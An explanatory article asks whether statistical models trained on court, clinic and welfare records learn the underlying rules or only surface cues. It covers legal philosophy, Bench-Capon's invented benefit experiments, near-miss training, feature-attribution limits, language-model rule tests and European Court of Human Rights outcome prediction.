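# Whether models trained on institutional records learn underlying norms or only surface patterns

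## Regularities, rules and purposes in institutional records

An institutional record is a document or data entry that an organisation such as a hospital, court, university or welfare office makes in the course of its work. Examples include test orders, judgments and ratings of applications to study. Researchers and companies fit statistical models to large collections of these records to predict how new cases will turn out. Many of the models predict well, but it is harder to tell what they have learned. The people who made the decisions were mostly trying to follow a statute, a professional standard, an admissions policy or some other norm. A model may have learned that norm from their decisions, or it may have learned only patterns that happen to accompany it, such as which form an applicant filled in or which doctor was on duty.

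Whether a model has learned an underlying norm or only a surface pattern matters little while the model only describes the past, but it matters more once the model advises a professional or takes over the professional's job. Such advice is already common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use a risk assessment tool when they decide on release before trial. It also describes a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. When outside researchers checked the model, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. This result shows that a good score in one place may mean little in another, but it doesn't prove that the model had learned the wrong thing. The paper traces such disappointing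 results to several causes, including differences between the population a developer had in mind and the one that a hospital or court serves.

Professionals also owe people reasons. An applicant whom an official turns down can ask why, and can appeal if the reason is bad. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) discusses language models that inform bail decisions, benefit assessments and medical triage. She points out that the usual methods for explaining these models list the input features that influenced a prediction, but don't show whether the prediction respects the norms of the field. If "type of form" tops the list, someone still has to know that it is no reason to refuse anybody. Leonelli would have experts write the relevant variables and their dependencies into an explicit probability model before any case arrives. That largely avoids having to extract norms from records,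 which most models of past decisions leave to the fitting procedure.

### Three things a model might learn

A court might waive its filing fee for anyone whose income falls below a fixed limit. A model trained on the court's files could learn a regularity, meaning a pattern that holds in the records whether or not anyone treats it as binding. For example, low-income applicants might nearly always use form B, even though nobody at the court thinks they must, and nobody would call a waiver mistaken because the applicant had used form A.

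The model could also learn the rule. A norm is a standard by which members of an institution judge a decision correct or mistaken. A rule is a norm stated as conditions for a decision, for example that a person whose income is under the limit pays no fee. A decision's rationale is the set of conditions that justify it, which may differ from whatever best predicts it.

The rule also has a purpose, which is what the court wants it to achieve. Here the purpose is presumably that nobody should lose the chance to bring a case for lack of money. A purpose matters most in unforeseen cases, such as that of an applicant who earns slightly more than the limit but can't use any of the money because the bank has frozen the account.

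These differences show up in behaviour, but only in the right test cases. A model that has learned only the regularity predicts well while new files resemble old ones, and goes wrong when the court redesigns its forms. A model that has learned the rule changes its answer when an applicant's income crosses the limit and everything else stays the same, and keeps its answer when only the form changes. Its answer should also differ from the record when a clerk mistakenly charged someone who qualified. A model that had learned the purpose would count the frozen account in favour of a waiver. This last behaviour is the hardest to test because competent judges may disagree about the case (some will apply the limit strictly), and when they do, the model can be marked only against the range of answers they give.

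### Predicting a rule and following it

Rules and regularities are easy to confuse because any rule that people mostly follow produces a regularity. Slattery (1998), in *Three Concepts of Law*, distinguishes them with an imaginary village where nearly all the adults go to the tavern on Saturday night and nearly all go to church on Sunday morning. The two habits would look alike in an attendance register. But only churchgoing is a rule, because the villagers think they ought to go and criticise people who don't, while nobody minds if a neighbour stays away from the tavern.

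Slattery takes the distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) imagines someone who has watched a traffic signal on a busy street for some time and can say that when the light turns red, the traffic will very probably stop. The observer predicts well, but sees red as a sign that traffic will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat red as a reason to stop and blame anyone who doesn't.

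Hart argued against theories on which "she had a duty to do it" means roughly "she would probably have suffered if she hadn't". One of his objections is that breaking a rule justifies punishment as well as making it likely. Another is that someone who has bribed the police and the court may have no chance of being punished for dodging military service, yet we can say without contradiction that this person had an obligation to serve. A model fitted to that court's files might correctly learn that people who pay bribes go free. This would improve its predictions, but the model would be wrong about what the law requires.

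The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in *The Path of the Law* (1897), where he said that by "the law" he meant prophecies of what the courts will in fact do. EBSCO's reference article *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* lists Holmes with the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin among the theorists who overlooked the side of rules that Hart stressed. But Holmes's view makes sense for the case he had in mind, a lawyer whose client wants to know what will happen, because a reliable forecast is most of what a lawyer can offer that client. The legal realists, who came after Holmes, held a similar view, which Green's *Hart's positivism* sums up as the claim that the question we really care about is how judges will rule.

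If Holmes is right, a model that predicts every judgment has learned all the law there is to learn. But his predictive view doesn't explain how a judge should decide. Slattery imagines a by-law that forbids people to "fenester" in the park, a word that nobody understands. A private citizen might try to predict how a court will read it. A judge can't settle the meaning that way, because predicting one's own ruling is circular, and predicting the appeal court's ruling only passes the problem to that court. The predictive view therefore suits a model that advises litigants much better than one that replaces the judge, because a model in the judge's place has to decide what the rule requires.

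A model may still be useful without accepting a rule or feeling bound by it. Hart allows for an observer who does not accept a group's rules but can report that the group accepts them and how its members use them. The model would need to learn the rule's content, that is, which conditions count. Slattery reads Hart as saying that an outsider can learn this from behaviour alone, but doubts it, except perhaps for rules as elementary as the one about red lights. When Marc offers Jeanette a drink in the tavern and she declines, she may be reproving his manners, keeping a religious vow or flirting, or she may just have had enough. An observer who knew nothing of the village's norms could not even list these possibilities.

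Models of court decisions have one advantage over Slattery's observer, because judgments frequently discuss what someone ought to have done and why. But judgments still give only a partial view of the rules. Hart remarks that identifying the rules from judgments involves a "somewhat shaky inference from particular decisions", and that its reliability varies with the interpreter's skill and the judges' consistency.

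### Many rules fit the same past

There is a more basic reason for the shakiness. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does it correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke sharpened the example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Define a strange operation, "quus", as follows:

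x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose every sum a person has ever done fits two rules equally well, "plus" and "quus". The rules differ for 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. The person's past answers don't settle which rule they were following.

Kripke went further and asked whether any fact, even one about the person's mind, could settle it. The statistical version of the problem is milder. Finitely many decisions fit many rules, and a learning procedure selects among them according to its built-in biases, often toward the simplest. This protects models from quus but not from form B, which is a very simple pattern.

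Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), objected to any theory that equates norms with regularities. A finite stretch of conduct fits countless regularities, so someone has to choose the one that counts, and that choice relies on the norm the theory was meant to explain. The theory also cannot account for mistakes. If the norm is the pattern in what people do, a decision that departs from the apparent pattern shows only that the pattern is more complicated than it looked. Model builders face the same problem in practice. If four decisions in a set of files don't fit the pattern, they may be the clerk's errors, or they may reflect an exception that the clerk knew about and the model builder does not. The model builder can't tell which from the decisions alone.

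In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) make the same distinction in the study of language. They deny that statistical regularity amounts to normativity, but argue that machine-generated wording can become a norm under some conditions, once people adopt it and institutions retain it. Something similar could happen to decisions. If clerks come to trust a model that relies on the form, "use form B or pay" may become an actual rule at that court after some years, and the files will then support the model's output.

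### What the clinic's folders left out

The observers in these arguments watch the conduct itself, whereas a model has only what somebody wrote down. Garfinkel (2000), in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German translation of a chapter from 1967, explains why relying on records makes the problem worse. Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist, wanted to find out what criteria a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, used to select applicants for treatment, which is close to the task of a model fitted to past decisions. His team worked through the folders of 661 cases, and soon had to hire sociology graduates as coders and let them infer what the folders did not state.

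The folders recorded some facts much more consistently than others. Coders could read the patient's sex directly in 99.5% of cases, the clinician at the intake interview in 99.7%, and the patient's occupation in 39%. One would expect the patient's motivation for therapy to matter a good deal to the choice, but coders could read it directly in only 28% of cases and found nothing about it in 32%. A model trained on these folders would nearly always have had data on which clinician met the applicant, but much less often on what that clinician thought of the applicant's motivation.

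Garfinkel explains the gaps in the clinic's folders by the effort of collecting information and, more importantly, by the folders' purpose, not by carelessness. A nurse can see a patient's age and sex at a glance, while an occupational history takes time and skill. Garfinkel argues that one could read the folders as an "actuarial" record, like a record of instalment payments, which uses standard terms and fixed rules so that anyone who knows the rules can read it as well as an insider can. The folders were hopeless when read this way. They made sense as a store of material that staff could later use, if challenged, to show that the clinic had dealt with the patient as it should. Garfinkel calls this the contractual use of the record and holds that it takes priority over other uses.

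Notes written for that use are fragmentary and allusive, like remarks to someone who already knows the story. To read them properly, staff drew on what they knew about the people in the record, the people who wrote it, how the clinic worked at the time of reading, their shared history with patients and colleagues, and the clinic's procedures, including its ways of reading a folder. A later entry could change what an earlier one had meant. A small change in procedure could also change the meaning of a term on a printed form, even if the wording stayed the same. A fitted model treats the records actuarially, as if a given entry always meant the same thing.

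It is unclear how far this carries over to other institutions, because Garfinkel studied one clinic with paper folders, and the account of how staff read them is an interpretation, not a measurement. Electronic systems with compulsory fields would close many of the gaps, but they would not remove another problem Garfinkel describes, which is that a form also works as a rule for the person filling it in. A clinician who must answer yes or no, and knows that neither is right for the patient, may distort the case by trying to be helpful.

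Zimmerman (1969), in *Record keeping and the Intake process in a Public Welfare Agency*, asks how records come to be treated as objective, impersonal accounts of people's lives, and what lets others use them in settings far from the purposes for which staff made them. Model training is another such setting. Even a complete record might not reflect a single rule. Liu and colleagues note that past decisions combine official policy, priority categories and staff discretion. They cite research on housing vouchers that found the priority categories were a loose mix of local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help.

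### How analysts fit and score a model

The usual procedure can take little account of these complications. An analyst turns each record into features, which are the inputs (income, type of form, the words of a document), and a label, which is the recorded value that the model should predict (waiver granted or refused). The fitting procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Because a model may memorise its examples, the analyst keeps some of the records out of the fitting, often about a fifth, and scores the model on those in what is called the held-out test.

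The plainest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. It flatters a model when one outcome dominates. If a court refuses 90 of 100 applications, a model that always answers "refused" is 90% accurate and useless. Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving each outcome class equal weight. For each class the analyst computes precision (of the cases that the model put in the class, the share that belonged there) and recall (of the cases that belonged there, the share that the model found), and combines them:

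F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes. The model that always refuses gets 0.95 for refusals and 0 for waivers, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. AUROC, another common score, applies to models that output a degree of confidence. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

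All of these scores compare the model's answers with the recorded answers, regardless of how the model reached its answers. The held-out records come from the same source as the training records, so a surface cue, a feature that predicts the label but gives no reason for the decision, will usually work as well in the test as in training. Scoring well by relying on such cues is called shortcut learning, a term that Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised in 2020. The standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails on a picture of a cow on a beach.

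A model that scores poorly on ordinary held-out files has not learned even the regularities in the records, but a high score doesn't show whether it has also learned the underlying norms. The score also measures agreement with the recorded labels, including mistaken ones, and sometimes the label is only a proxy for what people care about.

### The court with two forms

The fee-waiver court shows how wide the gap can be. It decided all 200 of its files correctly, waiving the fee for every low-income applicant and for no one else. In 196 of the files, low-income applicants used form B and the others used form A. Suppose for simplicity that half of the 200 applicants had low incomes, and that the four exceptions were two low-income applicants who used form A and two higher-income applicants who used form B.

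Suppose a model reads only the form and answers "waive" for form B and "charge" for form A. It gets 196 of 200 files right, or 98%. Its macro-F1 is 0.98, and so is its AUROC if ties count as half. These are excellent scores, but the model gets all four mismatched files wrong. Those are the only files in which the form and the income lead to different answers, so they are the only ones that can show whether a model has learned the rule or just the regularity.

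Adding the frozen bank account from earlier gives a case that separates the rule from the purpose as well:

| Applicant | Model that reads the form | Model that has the rule | Model that has the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, form B | Waive | Waive | Waive |
| Low income, form A | Charge | Waive | Waive |
| Higher income, form B | Waive | Charge | Charge |
| Just over the limit, account frozen, form A | Charge | Charge | Waive |

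An ordinary held-out test would not reliably detect any of this. If the analyst holds back 50 of the 200 files at random, they will include one mismatched file on average. There is about a 31% chance that they include none, in which case a model that uses only the form and a model that uses only the income both score 100%.

A fitted model would probably not rely on the form if income had its own column, since income explains the last few training files and the form does not. But if income is buried in scanned payslips while the type of form has its own field, the form is much easier to learn from. It would be worse if the clerk handed out form B only after deciding that an applicant qualifies. The form would then be a case of leakage, information in the input that became available only once the outcome was known, and the model would be recovering the decision from the form instead of predicting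 it.

Two people in 200 pay a fee that they do not owe. These errors are few but not random. They fall on poor applicants who picked up the wrong form, and they would immediately become more common if the court withdrew form B. A targeted test set would expose the problem. It consists of cases that only a model with one particular condition can answer correctly. On 100 mismatched files, the form reader's accuracy would fall from 98% to 0%.

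Real institutions seldom supply such files in bulk, so researchers have tried a range of ways to separate the cue from the reason:

- Invent cases in which a single known condition decides the outcome.
- Restrict the input to text that existed before the decision.
- Mask words or features that give the outcome away, and see how far the score falls.
- Compare predictions with and without the identity of the person who decided.
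- Give a model and human judges the same cases, and compare which facts move each of them.
- Separate the fact that a clinician ordered a test from the result of the test.
- Check the patterns that a model extracts against written professional guidelines.
- Try the model at another institution or in a later period.
- Score the same predictions against a second label, closer to what people care about.

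## Invented welfare and tort cases with a known rule

Researchers who write the rule themselves can generate as many mismatched files as they need, and they know the right answer to each. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, used this approach in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993) to test whether a neural network could learn a legal rule from past cases alone, and whether anyone could then find an acceptable rationale in the trained network. He chose an artificial problem because nobody can judge a network's rationale when the true rule is unknown.

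The networks in these experiments are small, with one to three "hidden" layers of units that compute weighted sums. Each network takes the facts of a case, coded as numbers, and produces an output between 0 (refuse) and 1 (pay). Training adjusts the weights used in the sums.

### A benefit for visiting a spouse in hospital

The invented benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

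1. The applicant has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

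The distance condition is a good test because the same distance counts for one applicant and against another, though it would be odd as welfare policy. The age condition is also awkward, since an applicant's sex matters only between 60 and 65.

These conditions depend on twelve features. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant features to see whether the network could ignore them. A program then generated 2,400 training cases, half of which met all six conditions. The other 1,200 were divided into six groups of 200, one for each condition. Every case in a group failed that group's condition, and the program filled in the remaining facts at random.

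On 2,000 new cases made the same way, the three networks scored between 98.75% and 99.25%, which Bench-Capon thought might be acceptable even in a legal application. The next test used applicants aged 0 to 100 who met every condition except possibly the one about age. Two of the networks would have granted the benefit to nearly all of them, including small children. The network with three hidden layers, which had the lowest overall score, took some account of age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. In a similar test of the distance condition, all three networks treated the condition as always satisfied.

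Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and ran each version 50 times with fresh data. After training on 2,400 cases, their networks scored about 99% on similar new cases. They scored 50–53% on the targeted test set for age, where refusing every applicant would have scored 57.5%. On the targeted test set for distance, half the applicants were eligible, and the networks scored 50%, the same as giving every applicant the same answer.

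In another test set, half the applicants were eligible, as usual, but each ineligible applicant failed exactly one of the six conditions (for example, a ten-year-old who met the other five). The networks scored 71–73% on this set.

### How four conditions can do the work of six

The networks scored high on ordinary cases because of how the program generated the ineligible applicants. It filled in most of their facts at random, so they failed 4.1 conditions on average. A network that had not learned the age condition could still refuse nearly everyone who was too young, because most of them had also missed contributions or had too much capital.

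Bench-Capon worked out how far this could go. Suppose a network checks four conditions correctly and ignores the other two. It catches the 800 applicants whom the program made to fail one of those four. This leaves 400. Assume that a random applicant fails any given condition half the time. Then the first of the four conditions catches 200 of the 400 by luck, the second catches 100 more, the third 50 and the fourth 25. Only 25 applicants get through wrongly, and the network makes no mistakes on the 1,200 eligible ones:

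(2,400 − 25) / 2,400 ≈ 98.95%

Even this figure is probably too low for a network that ignores age and distance. In the replication, a random applicant has about a 19% chance of having enough contributions, a 30% chance of having little enough capital, a 50% chance of being the spouse and a 50% chance of being in the UK. The chance of meeting all four conditions is therefore 0.19 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.4%. About six of the 400 applicants would pass, and the network would score 99.8%. Learning the age and distance conditions could then raise its score on the ordinary test by only about 0.2 percentage points.

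The networks were not applying the other four conditions strictly either. A network that applied those four strictly and ignored only age and distance would get a third of the near misses wrong. Near misses make up half of the test set, so it would score 83%, well above the 71–73% in the replication. The networks may have learned to add up signs of ineligibility and refuse people who showed several. That works when ineligible people fail four conditions, but under the real rule, failing one condition makes a person ineligible.

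### Training on near misses

Training on near misses, applicants who fail exactly one condition, should force a network to learn each condition even if ordinary cases don't. Bench-Capon, and later Steging and colleagues, retrained their networks on sets in which every ineligible applicant was a near miss. The 2021 replication also used larger training sets, to check whether the original networks had been trained on too little data. The table gives the replication's percentages of correct answers for networks with one hidden layer.

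| Training set | New ordinary cases | Near-miss test set | Targeted test: age | Targeted test: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 cases with near misses | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 cases with near misses | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

More data helped, but choosing the data better helped more. On the targeted tests, the network trained on 2,400 cases with near misses did much better than the one trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. But the first network scored lowest of all on ordinary cases, so an analyst who compared the networks only on those would have made the wrong choice.

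The age thresholds also moved closer to the correct ones. In 1993 the retrained networks accepted women from about age 45 and men from about 50, which is the correct five-year gap, but both thresholds were 15 years too low. The networks in the replication, trained on 50,000 cases that included near misses, used the correct thresholds of 60 and 65.

The small networks could learn the age and distance conditions from near misses, even with the 52 noise features present. Steging and colleagues also tried a simpler benefit with only these two conditions and no noise. In that version, the networks scored about 98% or better on both targeted tests even after training on ordinary cases. So the main obstacle in the full version was that the ordinary cases provided little training signal for these conditions.

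### Where near misses would come from

Bench-Capon recognized that someone must already know the conditions to build a set of near misses. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a given set of records resembles the ordinary cases or the near misses. The usual test score doesn't distinguish the two, because networks in the 1993 experiment scored about 99% when trained and tested on ordinary cases and about 98% when trained and tested on near misses.

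Real records might contain plenty of near misses anyway. Bench-Capon argued that people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so real refusals would mostly involve one or two failed conditions and figures close to the threshold. This assumes that claimants roughly understand the conditions, and Bench-Capon warned against relying on it too much. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, instead call the ordinary cases more realistic, because the program controls so little about them. Neither side offers data on real claims, but Bench-Capon's guess seems closer to how a benefit office works, since people far below pension age rarely apply for a pensioner's benefit. Real files would have a drawback, though. Age, savings and contribution records are related in real life, so one can easily stand in for another, whereas facts filled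 in at random are mostly unrelated.

An expert may be able to help without writing out the whole rule. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, reviews several other learning methods tried on the same benefit. In one, a program learned explicit rules from the cases, and an expert explained why particular cases had come out wrong. After six explanations, the program's rules were very accurate, with only a slightly wrong distance threshold. This took much less work than designing thousands of near misses, although the expert still had to know why each of the six decisions was right.

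The review also shows that different methods miss different conditions. A rule-learning program called HeRo reached high accuracy with a theory that left out contributions, but the neural networks had trouble with age and distance. A condition may therefore be important even if one accurate model leaves it out.

Steging and colleagues turned the targeted tests into a general procedure, which they compare to unit testing in software, where programmers check each component separately. The analyst first confirms that a model is accurate enough to examine, then has experts in the field design a test set for each condition of interest, and scores the model on those sets. The procedure works for any kind of model, but someone must be able to say what the right answer is when one condition changes. That is often hard for real judgments, and researchers may have to use a substitute, such as passages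 that lawyers have marked as important.

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested whether near misses still help when the records are poor. They generated 5,000 artificial cases from a formal model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (the right to a fair trial) that researchers had built with legal experts. In this model, 32 yes-or-no facts determine five issues, and the court finds a violation only if all five hold. They scored networks by the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

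With clean data, a network trained on ordinary cases scored 99.5 on similar cases but only 93.1 and 94.9 on targeted tests of the two most complex issues. Training on near misses raised those two scores to 98.3 and 99.1 and slightly improved the score on ordinary cases. The advantage was largest when there were few training cases. It persisted at every tested level of missing facts except when all were deleted, and on ordinary cases it also persisted with errors in up to about 30% of the facts.

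But the damage in these experiments was random, unlike the gaps in the clinic folders that Garfinkel studied. If records systematically omit the facts behind one condition, cases that fail only that condition will look just like approved ones. Steging and colleagues also concede that wherever experts have written down the full rule, a program that applies it directly would beat the network. The invented cases are therefore useful mainly for what they show about networks for which no such program exists.

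### Dutch tort law

The 2021 study also used a real rule, from the articles of the Dutch civil code on when someone must repair damage. The rule requires that someone suffered damage, that the act caused it, that the act was unlawful, and that the act can be imputed to the person who did it, either because that person was at fault or because law or common opinion makes them answerable. The fifth and last condition is that if the act violated a statutory duty, the duty must be meant to protect people against the kind of damage the victim suffered.

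This last condition makes purpose part of the rule, but the experiment does not test whether a network can understand a purpose. Each case consists of ten yes-or-no features, and one of them already records whether the duty had the right purpose, so the difficult legal judgment is made before the network receives the case.

Ten such features allow 1,024 cases, of which 112 create a duty to repair. Steging and colleagues trained some networks on all of the possible cases, and these networks scored 100% or nearly so. The researchers point out that a lookup table would have done as well. The results are more interesting for networks trained on only 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities. These networks scored 98–99% on new cases split evenly between outcomes, and 91–94% on a targeted test of imputability.

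A score of 91% on the imputability test is only slightly better than a model would get by always answering "yes". An act is imputable if at least one of three features is true (fault, law or common opinion), and this holds for seven of their eight combinations. The test therefore contains 112 cases where the right answer is "yes" and 16 where it is "no", so a model that ignored the condition and always answered "yes" would score 112/128, or 87.5%.

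The network with three hidden layers scored 91.5%. It made no mistakes on the "yes" cases, so it must have got about 11 of the 16 "no" cases wrong, or 68%. The study reports 87.5%, based on the network's average output, but that would mean an accuracy of 89%, not 91.5%. On either figure, the network's output would require most people who were not answerable for an act to pay for its consequences.

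A shortage of near misses in training probably explains this failure too. The stated coverage of 35.35% equals 362 of the 1,024 cases, which matches a training set of all 112 "yes" cases and 250 of the 912 "no" cases. Only 16 of the 912 "no" cases fail on imputability alone, so such a training set would have contained about four of them on average. A network that memorised those four and learned nothing general about imputability would get the other 12 wrong, close to the 11 that the three-layer network missed. The network with two hidden layers missed about seven, so it had learned at least part of the condition.

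### When the right features are not enough

Looking at which features a network uses would be easier than designing a targeted test for every condition. Bench-Capon tried an early version of this by running a network in reverse and listing the features that responded most strongly to "eligible". Most of the relevant features ranked near the top, but two noise features ranked above the applicant's sex, and distance and patient status barely responded.

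Analysts now have better tools, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most common. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings, and gives each feature its average contribution. LIME makes many small changes to one case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Both list the features with a number for each one's influence.

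In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues applied both tools to the welfare networks, whose faults they already knew. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP's results would have shown anyone who knew the rule that something was wrong. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 most influential features, and distance had about as much influence as the noise.

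SHAP showed no such warning signs for the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. The noise features had little influence, and the relevant ones, including distance and patient type, had a lot. Sex was the only exception, but this was harmless because sex affects so few applicants. The LIME results agreed. Yet this network scored only 60% on the targeted age test and 64% on the distance test, so it was using the right features in the wrong way.

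A list of influences can't easily reveal the difference, because it shows how much each feature matters but not how the features combine. Distance should count in favour of one applicant and against another, depending on whether the patient stays in hospital. A network that gets this wrong may still rely heavily on distance. Some versions of these tools also estimate the joint influence of pairs of features and might reveal more, but an analyst would still need to know the right combination. The experiment covers one invented benefit and small networks, so it can't show how often SHAP and LIME mislead in practice. It does show that a model can have high accuracy and a sensible list of features without having learned the rule, so a sensible list is less informative than a poor one.

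### Language models with the rule in front of them

Most recent tests with known rules use large language models, and many are easier because the rule is in the prompt and the model only has to apply it. A model that fails such a test can't reliably follow the rule, but one that passes might still be unable to infer the rule from past decisions.

In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) gave seven models puzzles about witnesses. The rule was to believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, the model should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie then says Bob is lying, Alice becomes credible again. In a simple chain like this, the model should believe the first witness whenever the number of witnesses is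 odd.

OpenAI's GPT-4o got 72% of the chains right. It could handle two witnesses, but with four or any larger even number it usually accepted the first statement and explained that nothing supported the accusers, although the rule required no support. In puzzles where several chains of accusation led back to the first witness, its score rose from 52% to 75% when the researchers merely shuffled the statements. Their order has no bearing on the answer, so the model was clearly relying on a surface cue. The right answer to these branching puzzles was "no" 91% of the time, and always answering "no" would have been more accurate than any of the six ordinary models. The seventh model, o1-preview, an early model built to reason before answering, solved all 75 of the simple chains it received and 92% of a selection of hard branching puzzles.

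These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and such results go out of date quickly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". One rule set was an invented statute on certifying spacecraft, which could not have been in any model's training data. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 spacecraft cases wrong, each time by rejecting an eligible applicant. When the researchers ran those seven cases ten times each, it failed every time. A prompt that told it to check the exceptions separately reduced these wrong rejections to four but added 20 wrong approvals. By April, the error rate under the same model name had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, with no announced change of version. The researchers work for Aethis, a company that develops a competing system,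 and they take the unannounced change as a reason to run rules in fixed code. The change is also a reason not to treat the March failures as a lasting limit on language models.

Comparing whole cases seems harder than applying a single rule. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), reasoning models had to find the significant differences between formally defined cases. They did well at spotting differences and scored 65–92% at placing facts in a hierarchy of legal concepts, but only 11–34% when they had to combine all the steps. They also used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones.

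Language models can also help make near misses. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) uses a language model to edit the facts that bear on one condition while the rule and the other conditions stay fixed, then trains a second model on the resulting pairs. The second model correctly judged whether a given piece of evidence decides the case 68% of the time, more often than any of the six methods it was compared with. This approach could make near misses much easier to produce, but it still requires a written rule.

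Fewer tests require a language model to infer a rule from decisions. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) does this with sets of similar judgments. Its error analysis found that additional training brought a small model's rules closer to the correct ones, with fewer inventions and a clearer separation of conditions from consequences. However, a model that produces an accurate rule may not decide cases by it. In a pilot comparison in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), researchers gave a leading language model a published rule and one party's past records, from which it had to infer how that party departed from the rule. It decided 347 of 360 new cases correctly. Given the same request twice, the model gave identical answers to all 360 cases, but the two rules it produced gave different results in 450 other possible cases.

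## Predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

Nobody can fully state the rule that decides a human rights case, so researchers who study real judgments can't produce near misses on demand, as Bench-Capon did. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that covers, among other things, torture (Article 3), fair trials (Article 6), private and family life (Article 8) and free expression (Article 10). The Court publishes its judgments online in a standard format, which gives researchers a great deal of text to study.

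Few complaints reach a judgment. The Court first decides whether an application is admissible, which depends largely on procedural rules, such as the requirement to try the national courts first. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, report that single judges turned away some 78,700 applications in 2015, when the Court gave 891 judgments on the merits. A judgment describes the procedure, the facts and the law (the parties' arguments and the Court's reasons), and ends with the ruling. In most studies, the model predicts from the facts whether the Court found a violation.

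### From 79% accuracy to legal realism

Aletras and colleagues trained and tested a model on 584 cases under Articles 3, 6 and 8, in half of which the Court had found a violation. They reduced each case to counts of common words and phrases, and grouped similar phrases into topics. Their model, a support vector machine, predicted the outcome from a weighted sum of these features. On held-out cases it was right 79% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. It was right 76% of the time when given only the account of what had happened to the applicant, but 62% when given only the section on the law.

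The researchers took this as some support for legal realism, here meaning the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But if judges applied a fixed rule without exception, the facts would predict the outcome perfectly, as they do for Bench-Capon's invented hospital benefit. Both realists and their opponents would therefore expect the facts to predict outcomes well, and Aletras and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be interpreted in a more rule-based way.

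The law section scored low because it was missing from 360 of the 584 cases. The researchers attributed this to inadmissible cases, which they had counted as non-violations. But only 292 cases were non-violations, so at least 68 cases in which the Court found a violation must also have lacked the section, perhaps because the program that split up the text failed to find it.

Some of the topics matched what lawyers know about the Court. For example, long prison sentences usually don't breach Article 3, the ban on inhuman treatment. Another topic, covering cases about someone's death, correctly predicted that the Court would tend to find no violation of Article 3. This is because the Court decides these cases mainly under Article 2, the right to life, and rarely goes on to consider Article 3 separately. The pattern is therefore not evidence that killing falls outside the ban on inhuman treatment.

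Later researchers got lower scores with similar methods. *The Judge Variable* (2025), which reviews this line of work, reports that accuracy fell consistently on larger datasets. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues, 2021) notes that the 2016 inputs still contained some of the Court's own arguments, which referred to the outcome. An earlier study by some of the same researchers corrected this and reached an average accuracy of 75% across nine articles of the Convention.

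Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, then applied neural networks to about 11,500 cases. They trained on cases up to 2013 and tested on cases from 2014 to 2018. Their best model was hierarchical BERT. BERT, a language model from Google, can take in only about 500 word pieces at a time, so they ran it on each paragraph of the facts separately and combined the results. The model reached a macro-F1 of 82.0, against 71.8 for a support vector machine. Replacing names and places with generic tags lowered its score by only about two points.

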